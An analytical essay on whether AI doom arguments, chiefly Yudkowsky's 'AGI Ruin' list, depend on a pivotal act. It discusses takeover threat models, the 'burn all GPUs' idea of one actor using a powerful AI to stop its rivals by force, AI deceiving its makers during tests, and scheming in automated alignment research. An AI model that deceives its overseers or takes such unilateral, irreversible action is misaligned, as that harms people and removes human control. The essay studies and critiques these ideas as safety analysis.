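# Whether AI doom arguments depend on a pivotal act

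## The 2022 list and the idea of a pivotal act

In writing about AI risk, a pivotal act is one large, discrete action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Writers usually imagine a single actor doing this with a very powerful AI of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the idea prominent. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 6 he argues that whoever builds such an AI first must perform a pivotal act with it. Critics answer that he assumes one particular way for the danger to end, and that much of the pessimism depends on that assumption.

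Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and plan across roughly the whole range of subjects that people can. Yudkowsky expects such systems to far exceed human ability soon after they appear. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, and a misaligned AI pursues something else. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that could carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he complains that nobody is on course to build even that. A few lines later he describes the goal more loosely, as getting a significant chance that anyone survives, by any strategy. These two descriptions set different goals if people can survive without an AGI that can perform a pivotal task, and most of the dispute is about whether they can.

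A theory of victory is an account of how the danger from advanced AI ends. The essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory* defines it as an endgame together with a plausible strategy for reaching it, and urges people who work on AI policy to say openly which one they hold. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues prefer the term "strategic visions" in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, and count wars over AI and the concentration of power among the dangers, along with takeover by misaligned machines. The pivotal act is a theory of victory that addresses the danger of takeover. It is worth separating from the rest of Yudkowsky's argument because he does not present it as one option among several.

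### The list

The list has 43 items in three sections. Items 10 to 36 set out the technical difficulties of alignment, and items 37 to 43 are a bleak assessment of the people working on it. In his preface, Yudkowsky grants that alignment is possible in principle, and he thinks ordinary science would solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries. In the opening section, items 1 to 9, he argues that nobody will get the hundred years or the retries, and that nobody can settle for an easier problem instead.

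Yudkowsky begins with the danger from a single system. He argues that AI will not stop at human level (item 1), citing AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself. He then argues that a capable enough system with a moderately good channel to the outside world can acquire overwhelming power (item 2), for instance by ordering proteins from a laboratory and having an unwitting accomplice mix them into the first stage of a nanotechnology factory. He concludes that there is no chance to try again after a serious failure at a dangerous level of ability (item 3).

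Yudkowsky argues that other builders will catch up even if the leaders hold back or build only weak systems (items 4 and 5), so the AI must be able to stop them (item 6). He denies that any weak AI could do this (item 7) and adds that an AI's abilities can't be neatly separated, since a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones too (item 8). He concludes that even the builders of a safe AGI would have to run a machine capable of killing everybody (item 9).

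### From Arbital to item 6

The term "pivotal act" is older than the 2022 list. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon (2022) dates its first write-up to 2015, on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky was drafting background reading for alignment researchers. Raemon first heard people discuss it in 2020, and suspects most of them picked the phrase up from context and never read the definition.

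Arbital's *Pivotal act*, as revised in late 2021, uses the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Before that revision, "pivotal" also applied to catastrophes. The entry calls the phrase a "guarded term", one that people will want to stretch. For example, a researcher with a grant for AI safety might write a paper on unemployed truck drivers and justify it by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. The definition is meant to block such arguments, in which an action only adds a little to a large pool of good things.

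The entry illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. Someone deals until an ace turns up. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on as before.

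Some of Arbital's examples would not satisfy item 6. In one, an AI uploads fifty human researchers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they experience some 27 years for each day outside. This would not stop rivals, but it qualifies because it would give the researchers time to solve alignment without hurry. Raising human intelligence far above today's best also qualifies, and might not require AI. A unified world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is only a "borderline" case. By 2022 Yudkowsky was using "pivotal act" more narrowly, to mean whatever prevents other people from building the fatal system.

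The narrower use fits a strategy that MIRI (2017) laid out in a fundraising post. Reasoning backwards from a good long-run future, MIRI argued that humanity will need a stable period in which to think about what it wants. Before that, something must end the "acute risk period", the time during which someone could build an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was a "minimal aligned AGI", one with no more ability than necessary, used for a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks. The project that built it would need a large enough lead over its competitors to spend time on safety. MIRI allowed that AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a multinational collaboration, and acknowledged in a footnote that other, less likely paths to a good outcome still deserve some of the world's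 resources.

The phrase spread after Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, debated the difficulty of alignment over text chat on 5 September 2021 and MIRI published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky opened by saying that even if many social difficulties went away, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to the point of destroying the world. After that, too many actors would have it. Before then, he wrote, somebody had to use an AGI to do something that would "flip the gameboard". If people could do this without an AGI, he argued, they could do it now, and he knew of no such action.

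Ngo suggested a different act, having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can, and did not dispute the timetable. Yudkowsky thought a machine that engineers nanotechnology might be enough, and that Ngo's act would take a more dangerous one that writes AI code and models human psychology in detail. Ngo later admitted that his intuitions about pivotal acts were not very specific. He was unsure about the geopolitics and about how much time would separate roughly human-level AI from AI that threatens everyone. He expected the earlier systems to bring great wealth and scientific advances first, which would make people take AGI much more seriously. This is the beginning of another theory of victory, but Ngo expected to say little more than that various things could not be ruled out, and he offered to talk about how cognition works instead.

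Item 6 condenses Yudkowsky's opening message from that chat into a paragraph. The version of the list now on MIRI's site, last updated in May 2025, replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in items 6 and 7. It keeps the older phrase in items 11 and 30, which suggests a change in wording more than in view. Items 4, 5 and 9 are unchanged. A new introduction explains why an intelligent machine need not be kind and why almost any goal gives it reasons to seek power. The 2022 text assumed both. The last section is much shorter and no longer numbered, so the numbering stops at 36.

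A small edit to item 6 matters more than the new label. In 2022 the item began "We need to align the performance of some large task"; it now begins "Success in AI alignment means aligning the performance of some large task". A critic could dispute the original claim by pointing to another solution. Now that the large task is part of what success means, a critic who expects the world to get by without it seems to have changed the subject. But the supporting reasoning is nearly word for word the same, and it still concerns what a competitive world requires.

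### What "burn all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all the world's GPUs, the graphics processing units that companies use to train and run most AI. In the dialogue with Ngo, he says "melt" instead, and describes a swarm of self-replicating machines, too small to see, that would spread through the open air and destroy only those chips.

He says he does not advocate burning the GPUs. His stated reason is that the machines would have to work throughout the messy outdoor world, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He calls the example "a mild overestimate" of how powerful an AI would have to be to keep anyone else from destroying the world within six months or three years. The overestimate matters because if burning the GPUs took exactly the minimum power, it would be the easiest sufficient act and therefore the right one, and he could not disown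 it.

Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, asking how each method would align a system that could shut down every GPU on Earth. He reports that many methods fail immediately, because the AI in question either could not do anything so large or would no longer be easy to align if it could. Critics who think nobody needs an AI that strong will find the test far too strict, which is one reason the dispute over pivotal acts affects technical arguments even when nobody mentions pivotal acts.

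He also chose an example that he can repudiate when somebody takes offence, because all the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss. But he told Ngo that the act he really had in mind was outside the window too, so his disclaimer applies to burning GPUs, not to the general plan. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, was unsure whether item 6 recommends that AI companies plan to burn each other's chips, but noted that people could certainly read it that way. He warned that a company with such intentions would frighten its rivals into racing.

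### Three claims in one phrase

Arguments about pivotal acts go in circles partly because the phrase runs three claims together:

1. Something must end the acute risk period.
2. What ends it must be a discrete event.
3. One actor must bring that event about, using powerful AI, against the will of others.

The discussion under Raemon's post ended roughly with agreement that a plan needs a safe end state, but not on the rest of the pivotal act idea. One commenter objected that the term artificially separates some actions from the rest and sends people looking for heroics. The commenter granted that an armed team storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but said that most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from many layers of defence. Another replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major,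 deliberate step. Neither gave much argument for their position. Layers help only if an early failure stays small enough for the next layer to catch, and the reply assumes the default that is in dispute. Still, the objector agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan implies. Raemon thought the all-or-nothing part might be dispensable, provided that a plan, or several plans together, gets the world out of the acute risk period.

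Raemon was stricter about delay. He objected that people had begun to call anything that postpones AGI by a few years a pivotal act, even though postponement alone doesn't end the danger. A commenter reasonably suggested that a delay can count if it comes with a way to use the time, or if it can last as long as alignment work takes.

Yudkowsky words the claim about a lone actor more loosely than the other two. In the dialogue he speaks of "the first actor or actors", and in item 6 the number with AGI is "few or one". He makes the hostility explicit only in item 7, where he describes the other builders as opponents of about equal strength who do not want anyone to solve the problem for them. Several governments acting together would fit the wording of item 6 well enough, though not the picture most readers take from it.

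Whether the world ends up unipolar or multipolar is a separate question from how it gets there. A world is unipolar if one actor or authority decides what AI gets built, and multipolar if several independent actors do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers favour one another and can detect cheats. So a world agreement can be a singleton if it is binding enough. An agreement that governed AI but not taxes or borders would not meet Bostrom's definition, though it would make the world unipolar as far as AI is concerned,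 with every national government still in place.

So the world could become unipolar without anyone imposing it. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force, when its opponents have real power, could be costly and dangerous, and that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A negotiated authority would avoid much of the first risk, which a pivotal act by one company runs in full, but it would still carry the second. The remaining question is whether Yudkowsky's case for doom needs such an authority, a sudden act, or only the claim that the acute risk period has to end somehow.

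## How the spread of AI sets a deadline

Items 4 and 5 give Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that the acute risk period must end. He argues that no group will long remain the only one able to build a dangerous AI. If a careful group did, it could spend a century on alignment, or decide to build nothing.

In item 4 he replies to people who suggest simply not building AGI. GPUs are everywhere, he writes, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them. He guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. Over time, he argues, actors will need a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power to do it. If all the strongest actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. He sees little cooperation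 even among the strongest actors, and complains that some large laboratories, such as Facebook AI Research, have leaders who openly scorn talk of AGI safety.

Item 5 is about builders who hope to stay safe by making only a weak system. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is passively safe because it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals. He argues that a weak system may be harmless and even useful, but building one does not change what the next group can build, so Facebook could still catch up with the leader six months later and destroy the world.

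The leader's head start varies from item to item in the text on MIRI's site, but the argument works with any of these figures as long as alignment takes longer than the head start and the number of capable actors keeps rising. Yudkowsky also treats the time limit and the lack of retries as separate problems, and thinks either one alone would put humanity in terrible danger by historical standards. So removing the deadline would not remove the whole case for doom.

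*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, written for the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for explicit premises and a conclusion, claims that careless builders will produce dangerous systems by default. This is a much weaker claim than that the most careful builders will fail too, but it is enough to set a deadline once the technology is widely available, because sooner or later someone will run a powerful AGI without the safeguards. The essay predicts ruin within five years of the invention of AGI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people do, and plausibly within three months or a year. In response to this deadline, it recommends a pivotal act or some other way of pausing development and spread for as long as researchers need.

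### An illustrative model

"Sooner or later" is vague, and a small model makes it more exact. Yudkowsky offers no such formula, and the inputs here are invented for illustration. Let N be the number of capable actors, meaning companies, states or groups able to build an AI that could destroy the world if it were misaligned. Let a be the yearly rate at which each of them launches a misaligned system, and d the share of those systems that somebody or something stops in time. The hazard rate, which is the chance per year of an irreversible AI catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is then

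h = N × a × (1 − d)

The chance of getting through a very short time dt is 1 − h dt. Multiplying these chances together for every moment up to time T gives the chance of surviving that long:

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ N·a·(1 − d) dt)

The integral is the total hazard accumulated by time T. Suppose N is 6 (the leader and the five others in item 4), each launches a misaligned system once a decade on average (a = 0.1), and the world stops half of these systems (d = 0.5). The hazard rate is then 0.3 a year, the total hazard over ten years is 3, and the chance of surviving those ten years is about 5 percent. If the world stops 99 percent of the systems, the hazard rate falls to 0.006 a year and ten-year survival rises to 94 percent.

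That favorable result depends on N staying at 6. Going from one capable actor to six in two years, as in item 4, means growth of about 2.4-fold a year. If the number only doubles each year after that, with d still at 0.99, the chance of having survived falls below 50 percent after a little over six years. After ten years, there are more than 6,000 capable actors and the chance is about 0.01 percent. With d at 0.5, the chance would fall below 50 percent after about a year and a half, so a fiftyfold cut in the share of systems that get through delays that point by only about five years.

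If defences also improve, so that the share that gets through, 1 − d, starts at 0.01 and falls by three-quarters each year while N doubles, the hazard rate halves every year. The total hazard over all future time is then only about 0.009, and the chance of surviving forever is about 99 percent, even in a world with thousands of capable actors.

| Capable actors | Share of misaligned systems stopped | Period | Chance of survival |
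|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 percent | 10 years | 5 percent |
| 6 | 99 percent | 10 years | 94 percent |
| 6, doubling yearly | 99 percent | 10 years | 0.01 percent |
| 6, doubling yearly | 99 percent at first, with the rest shrinking fourfold a year | all time | 99 percent |

Lasting safety therefore requires the integral to stay small however far ahead one looks. A low hazard rate is not enough if it never falls. If 1 − d only halved each year, it would just offset the growth in N, and the hazard rate would stay at 0.006. The chance of survival would then fall to one half after about 115 years and eventually approach zero. That is slightly longer than the century Yudkowsky asks for, but he also asks for unlimited retries.

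The model also matches what he says about restraint. In the case where N doubles and d stays at 0.99, if the original six actors never launch anything, ten-year survival rises only from 0.014 percent to 0.015 percent, because almost all the danger comes from actors who arrived later. A sponge does even less, since it doesn't change N, a or d. But this slightly understates the effect of restraint. Latecomers learn from the leaders' published methods and products, so if the leaders stopped, N would probably grow more slowly. Restraint could then delay the danger for much longer than the leader's head start, but it would not remove it.

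The derivation doesn't require a single winner or a sudden remedy. The danger grows because many actors can each cause it, and it would grow in the same way if they were all equal and none got ahead. A pivotal act stops *N* from growing, usually by leaving one actor in control. An enforced halt would also hold *N* down, or bring *a* close to zero by making launches rare. Alignment methods that everyone can use would lower *a* directly, while defence by many AI systems and gradually making the world less vulnerable would raise *d*. A critic who rejects the pivotal act can accept items 4 and 5 in full and still have hope, but has to say which of the three factors will change and why it will do so fast enough.

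### Where the model is weak

The most doubtful assumption is that launches are independent of each other. Suppose the world's defences are equally likely to stop every misaligned system or none. The average value of d is 0.5, as in the first row of the table, but ten-year survival is about 50 percent instead of 5, because if the defences work, further launches do no harm, however many there are. Much of the uncertainty about AI is of this kind. A given alignment method either works on very capable systems or it doesn't, so a hundred groups that use the same method, or run copies of the same model, are closer to one independent trial than to a hundred.

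The model also makes the odd assumption that nobody reacts to anything that happens. Six actors with a = 0.1 would launch about six misaligned and potentially world-ending systems in ten years. In the case where N doubles, the expected number is almost 900, with 99 percent of them stopped. Governments and companies that had lived through even a few such attempts would hardly carry on as before. Item 3, on the lack of second chances, concerns failures that nobody stops, so it gives no reason to think people wouldn't learn from the ones they stopped.

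Nobody has measured a or d, and the results depend heavily on both. If each actor launches a misaligned system once a century instead of once a decade, the 5 percent in the first row becomes 74 percent. N also can't double forever. If it levelled off at 50 with d at 0.99, the hazard rate would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05 a year, and the chance of survival would halve about every 14 years. That is still a deadline, but a much gentler one than in the third row. Whatever values replace these invented ones, the chance of survival goes to zero if N keeps growing and the rest of the product does not shrink at least as fast.

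Finally, N counts everyone above a fixed level of AI ability, the level at which a misaligned system could destroy the world. An AI that could do so against the defences of 2026 might fail against better ones. If the level rises as fast as the followers improve, N stops growing, and items 4 and 5 become much weaker. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, but he has to argue for that elsewhere in the list, because the spread of AI doesn't show how fast defences will improve.

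### How fast AI spread in 2026

There is some evidence about the growth of N, at least, and much of it concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, because a model's lag grows by one day each day. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its release and DeepSeek-R1 by 130, so these figures do not suggest that the gap has steadily closed since 2024.

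The research group Epoch AI gets similar results on its own index. *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Hacking ability has spread more slowly. In October 2026 the best open model on the index's cybersecurity version was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months before. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

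*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

Even ten months is well short of item 4's two years, and competitors with closed models are closer still. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI calculates that the average four-month lag of open models corresponds to 8 points, so Google was perhaps six weeks behind. Besides Anthropic, five companies (OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the makers of Kimi and GLM) were within about seven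 months of the best public models by at least one measure. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's guess of five others in two years looks cautious, at least for the abilities that benchmarks measure. None of these tests measures the ability to destroy the world, and the last steps towards that ability could spread more slowly than the earlier ones.

Public models may also be a poor guide to the leader's real position. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills's November report for Axios (2026), more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. Raschka likewise cautions that laboratories may have reached a given score in private before any public model did. If the first dangerous system is one of these hidden models, its owner will have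 a longer head start than the published lags suggest.

An unreleased AI system still adds to the hazard. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased systems. A launch, as the model defines it, includes a company's own use of its system. Some of the insiders in Mills's report wanted their companies to stop training new systems altogether. That would lower *a* for the companies that stopped, but according to item 4, others can be expected to undo this kind of restraint.

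### Catching up with the leader and reaching a dangerous level

All these lags measure the distance to a leader who keeps improving. Item 4 is about reaching a fixed level, which is easier. A developer who always stays six months behind the leader still reaches every level the leader reached, six months later. Evidence that the leaders are holding or even widening their lead is therefore no evidence that a given ability will stay limited to a few developers. A lead helps only if the leader uses the time to do something, such as raising the level at which an AI becomes dangerous.

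An experiment with GLM-5.3 illustrates the difference. The model scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, clearly behind the leaders' 171. Epoch's researchers gave it published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Working offline and without human help, it turned the fixes into attacks on six recent versions, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The resulting web pages could read files off a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not repeat this with the Chrome browser. Stealing files is very far from destroying the world, but the attack required only a certain level of skill, which a model that anyone can download had reached.

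The spread of hacking ability had already affected the debate about restraint. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that the progress of open models meant the controversy over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, no longer mattered. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren took them to believe that nobody could keep such abilities from malicious users any longer. That conclusion was somewhat early by Epoch's measure, since in October the best open model still scored 160, against 165 for the preview version of Mythos from April. A lead of at least six months is useful if defenders use it to repair software, but it is consistent with item 4's prediction of only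 a delay.

Staying in front costs more every year because it takes more computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies use that capacity to run models as well as to train them, so it is only a rough sign of what a leading training run costs, but it helps explain why so few companies compete for first place. Meanwhile, repeating what a leader has already done gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after someone first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year.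 Two years later it is falling 4.7-fold a year, which still makes the same performance a hundred times cheaper in three years.

These are the costs of running a finished model, so the 13-fold figure does not include training. Someone who builds a system from scratch must also pay to train it, but someone who downloads a model doesn't. That makes open weights especially important for N, because a single release above the dangerous level would raise it from a handful of capable actors to everyone with the hardware to run the model. That increase would be much larger than the yearly doubling in the illustrative model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

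The uneven distribution of chips is the best evidence on the other side. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They attribute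 much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to American export controls.

If a world-destroying AI needs a data centre like Colossus 2, only a few companies and states can build one for now, and N could stay small for years. But China's best open model has so far been no more than about three months behind the public leaders, even though a shortage of chips leaves China with much less computing power. The shortage may matter more later, particularly if the leaders use their extra capacity to run many AI researchers. Based on the public figures for 2026, the first company to reach a dangerous level could expect to have between six weeks and ten months, plus whatever private lead it had, before somebody else got there.

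## Why the list says only a powerful AI could stop the others

In items 6, 7 and 9, Yudkowsky argues that only a very powerful AI could stop the other builders, and that such an AI would be able to kill everyone. He spreads the reasoning over several paragraphs. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Others will soon be able to destroy the world with AI, and sooner or later one of them will (items 4 and 5).
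2. So somebody has to stop them (item 6).
3. People cannot stop them unaided, and a weak AI would not be enough help (item 7).
4. So a powerful AI has to stop them (item 6).
5. An AI that could do this could also kill everyone (items 7 and 9).
6. So alignment has to work on an AI that could kill everyone.

The inference at the first "so" is a little hasty, because the hazard would also stay low if the other builders' systems turned out to be aligned, or if somebody caught the misaligned ones in time. But we can suppose that neither happens.

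Yudkowsky supports the fifth step with his GPU example. A system that burned every GPU would know how to build nanotechnology and have its makers' permission to build it, and he thinks any realistic way of holding off half a dozen rival builders would take a similar system. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the features that keep it from melting down. Its makers also could not rehearse the act. In item 11 of the version on MIRI's site, he points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to learn in some safe, cheap setting and then act far outside it, and both its skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over.

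Some defenders of the list also argue that an AI able to shut down its makers' rivals could probably get past its makers' safeguards too, because the rivals guard their data centres about as well as its makers do. This is persuasive for any act that works by force, but much less relevant to one that works by consent, since a system that helps two governments reach an agreement doesn't have to defeat anybody's security.

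### The dilemma about weak acts

People often suggest using AI only for some limited purpose that seems safe. Yudkowsky usually answers, as in item 5, that this won't stop the next laboratory. Otherwise he says that the purpose requires powerful thinking that isn't passively safe.

In item 7, Yudkowsky uses these answers to argue that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning something an AI could do while too weak to be dangerous that would still keep every other AGI from destroying the world. If the task is easy enough for such an AI, people could do it today without waiting for one. If it is too hard for people, the AI that does it is not passively safe. He also sees no reason why a weak pivotal act should exist.

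Yudkowsky makes the same point jokingly in the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, where he offers to build a perfectly safe AI that outputs a plan for saving the world. It is a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" If an AI's plan is one that people could carry out, he asks, why had nobody thought of it already? If it was hard to find, the AI had to understand many complicated things to find it, and he considers that the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, adds that a plan strong enough to steer history past every obstacle must contain ways of correcting its own course, and that these would also work against people who later wanted to redirect it. So in their view, an AI that only writes plans for people to follow is not much safer than one that acts.

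The dilemma has a logical gap, though, because many tasks are beyond people but safe for a machine. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and no one fears it. Yudkowsky accepts this point. He told Ngo that if designing nanomachines involved nothing different in kind from protein folding, people could perhaps do it safely with the next version of AlphaFold. He also conceded that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem, somewhat out of human reach, would save the world, a shallow program that had memorised a great many proof patterns might produce it, and he would switch to that line of research at once.

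Item 7 amounts to the claim that no task that would save the world resembles predicting a protein's shape or proving a theorem. No general principle establishes this. Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have looked for such a task without finding one. That is weaker evidence than his tone suggests, because anyone who found an act that outsiders would think outrageous would have good reason to keep quiet about it, as Yudkowsky did about the one he actually had in mind.

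Yudkowsky asked Ngo where his knowledge, as opposed to his ignorance, implied that alignment was doable. Ngo then complained that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". He had a point, because anyone answering in those terms must produce a complete plan for saving the world, and anything less counts in favour of doom. But hoping that someone will find a solution isn't a plan, and the only way to make progress is to examine particular proposals.

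### What people lack today

The first half of the dilemma rests on the assumption that if people cannot do something today, they are not clever enough. They may instead lack time, money, evidence or political will. For example, a thousand engineers might be able to do a job in ten years but have only two. Many copies of an AI with ordinary engineering skill could finish it much sooner, and no copy would have to be cleverer than the engineers. Such a workforce might still not be passively safe, since a very large number of fast, competent workers could do great harm together.

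The plan to demonstrate the danger to legislators lacks evidence. Ngo suggested that AI might provide arguments, demonstrations or proofs compelling enough to scare the world's main decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst domain in which to try to align anything. That is a good objection to having an AI persuade legislators, but it doesn't address the possibility of researchers using an AI's behavior as evidence. For example, they could show a committee a system that deceives its own makers during a test. The system wouldn't need to be persuasive, and this evidence wouldn't have been available before the system existed.

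Something like this had already alarmed the AI company insiders in Mills's report, without superhuman persuasion. But alarming people who work on AI is far easier than alarming every government that could host a large data centre. The demonstration also has to come early, from a system still too weak to do what the demonstration is meant to warn about. Legislators may well see a failure in such a system as a fault for engineers to fix.

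Ngo's other political suggestion was to monitor all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky answered that, judging by countries' past behavior, they would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that any monitoring they did accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the plan relied little on the AI, so people could just as well try it now, but he asked readers not to because he expected it to backfire.

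That last remark is too hasty. Inspectors would need to find out what a rival's chips are doing without learning all of the rival's secrets, and to trust equipment that the rival could have tampered with. People could probably solve these engineering problems with enough time and money. An AI that looked for flaws in the designs or sorted through satellite images could make inspection much cheaper without being any smarter than the inspectors. This would help a great deal if two governments both wanted an agreement but held back for fear of cheating. Yudkowsky's remark about past behaviour, however, concerns governments that don't want an agreement. Cheaper inspection wouldn't change their minds, although good evidence might.

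Speeding up alignment research is harder to defend as a weak act. Yudkowsky gave Ngo several reasons why an AI that does science is more dangerous than one that proves theorems. People have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments. The only way he could think of for a mind barely smarter than a human to change the situation was to build a friendly AI. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an AI that people could trust with the job would have to be fully aligned already. *Can an AI do our alignment homework for us?* similarly concludes that an AI can do the homework only if people are already in a position to do it themselves.

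Whether an untrustworthy AI could help solve alignment depends on why people haven't solved it themselves. If nobody would recognise a correct solution, the AI is no help, because nobody could tell its good advice from sabotage. If people could solve the problem but would need thirty years, an AI that could do the work in two would be very useful. People could check its work as it went, or wipe its memory, ask the same question again and compare the answers. In mathematics, checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. It is doubtful that alignment is like this, since a flawed method may look sound until someone applies it to a system able to exploit the flaw.

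*Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats the idea as promising enough to work on, but lists ordinary ways it could fail, in addition to deliberate scheming by an AI. There may be too little data, too little money and staff, or too little time to do the work even after someone has an AI capable of it. Its author therefore considers restraint in building more capable systems extremely important. But if the research can succeed only while other builders hold back, something else has to make them hold back.

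### How dangerous a useful AI has to be

The other half of the dilemma leaves out the wide range of systems between "not passively safe" and "able to kill everyone". A system in that range might do serious damage, for instance by breaking into hospital computers, while its makers or a government could still shut it down. People survive such failures and learn from them. Yudkowsky mentions one tactic for staying within that range, which is to limit how much an AI can attend to at once, raise the limit slowly, and go no higher than the job requires. He does not think that this and similar tactics together would make the problem safe. How much they help depends on how powerful an AI the job requires.

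Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had often argued with Yudkowsky about this, objected before the list appeared that nobody knew enough to say whether it was true. He wanted AI to do a wide variety of things, such as running factories, helping with alignment, and negotiating and enforcing agreements between laboratories. He found it entirely plausible that many kinds of limited systems could greatly speed up research. He thought Yudkowsky's concrete claims about what different kinds of systems could and could not do were weakly supported, and called his claims about what a pivotal act requires "pretty speculative". He also distrusted Yudkowsky's habit of asking for one simple story about what the AI does. Someone in 1800 with a crystal ball showing the year 2000 would fail that test, he argued, because the true story would be far too complicated.

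This undermines the confident claim that nothing like a weak pivotal act exists, but it does not identify one. If we don't know what limited systems can do, we can't promise that they will be enough.

The speed of AI progress also matters. If AI passes from roughly human ability to overwhelming ability in a few weeks, nobody will have time to use the systems in between. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected this phase to be short, "Less than 5 years, say, to put numbers on things." That could still mean several years, long enough for a large workforce of roughly human-level AIs to design and build a good deal of inspection equipment. His pessimism about weak acts is much more plausible if the phase lasts a month.

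### The next builder

Yudkowsky replies that none of these kinds of help would stop the next builder. His example in item 7 is "setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter" to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thinks this would be cool but would not stop Facebook AI Research, and that if somebody did stop Facebook, an eager open-source group would destroy the world a year later.

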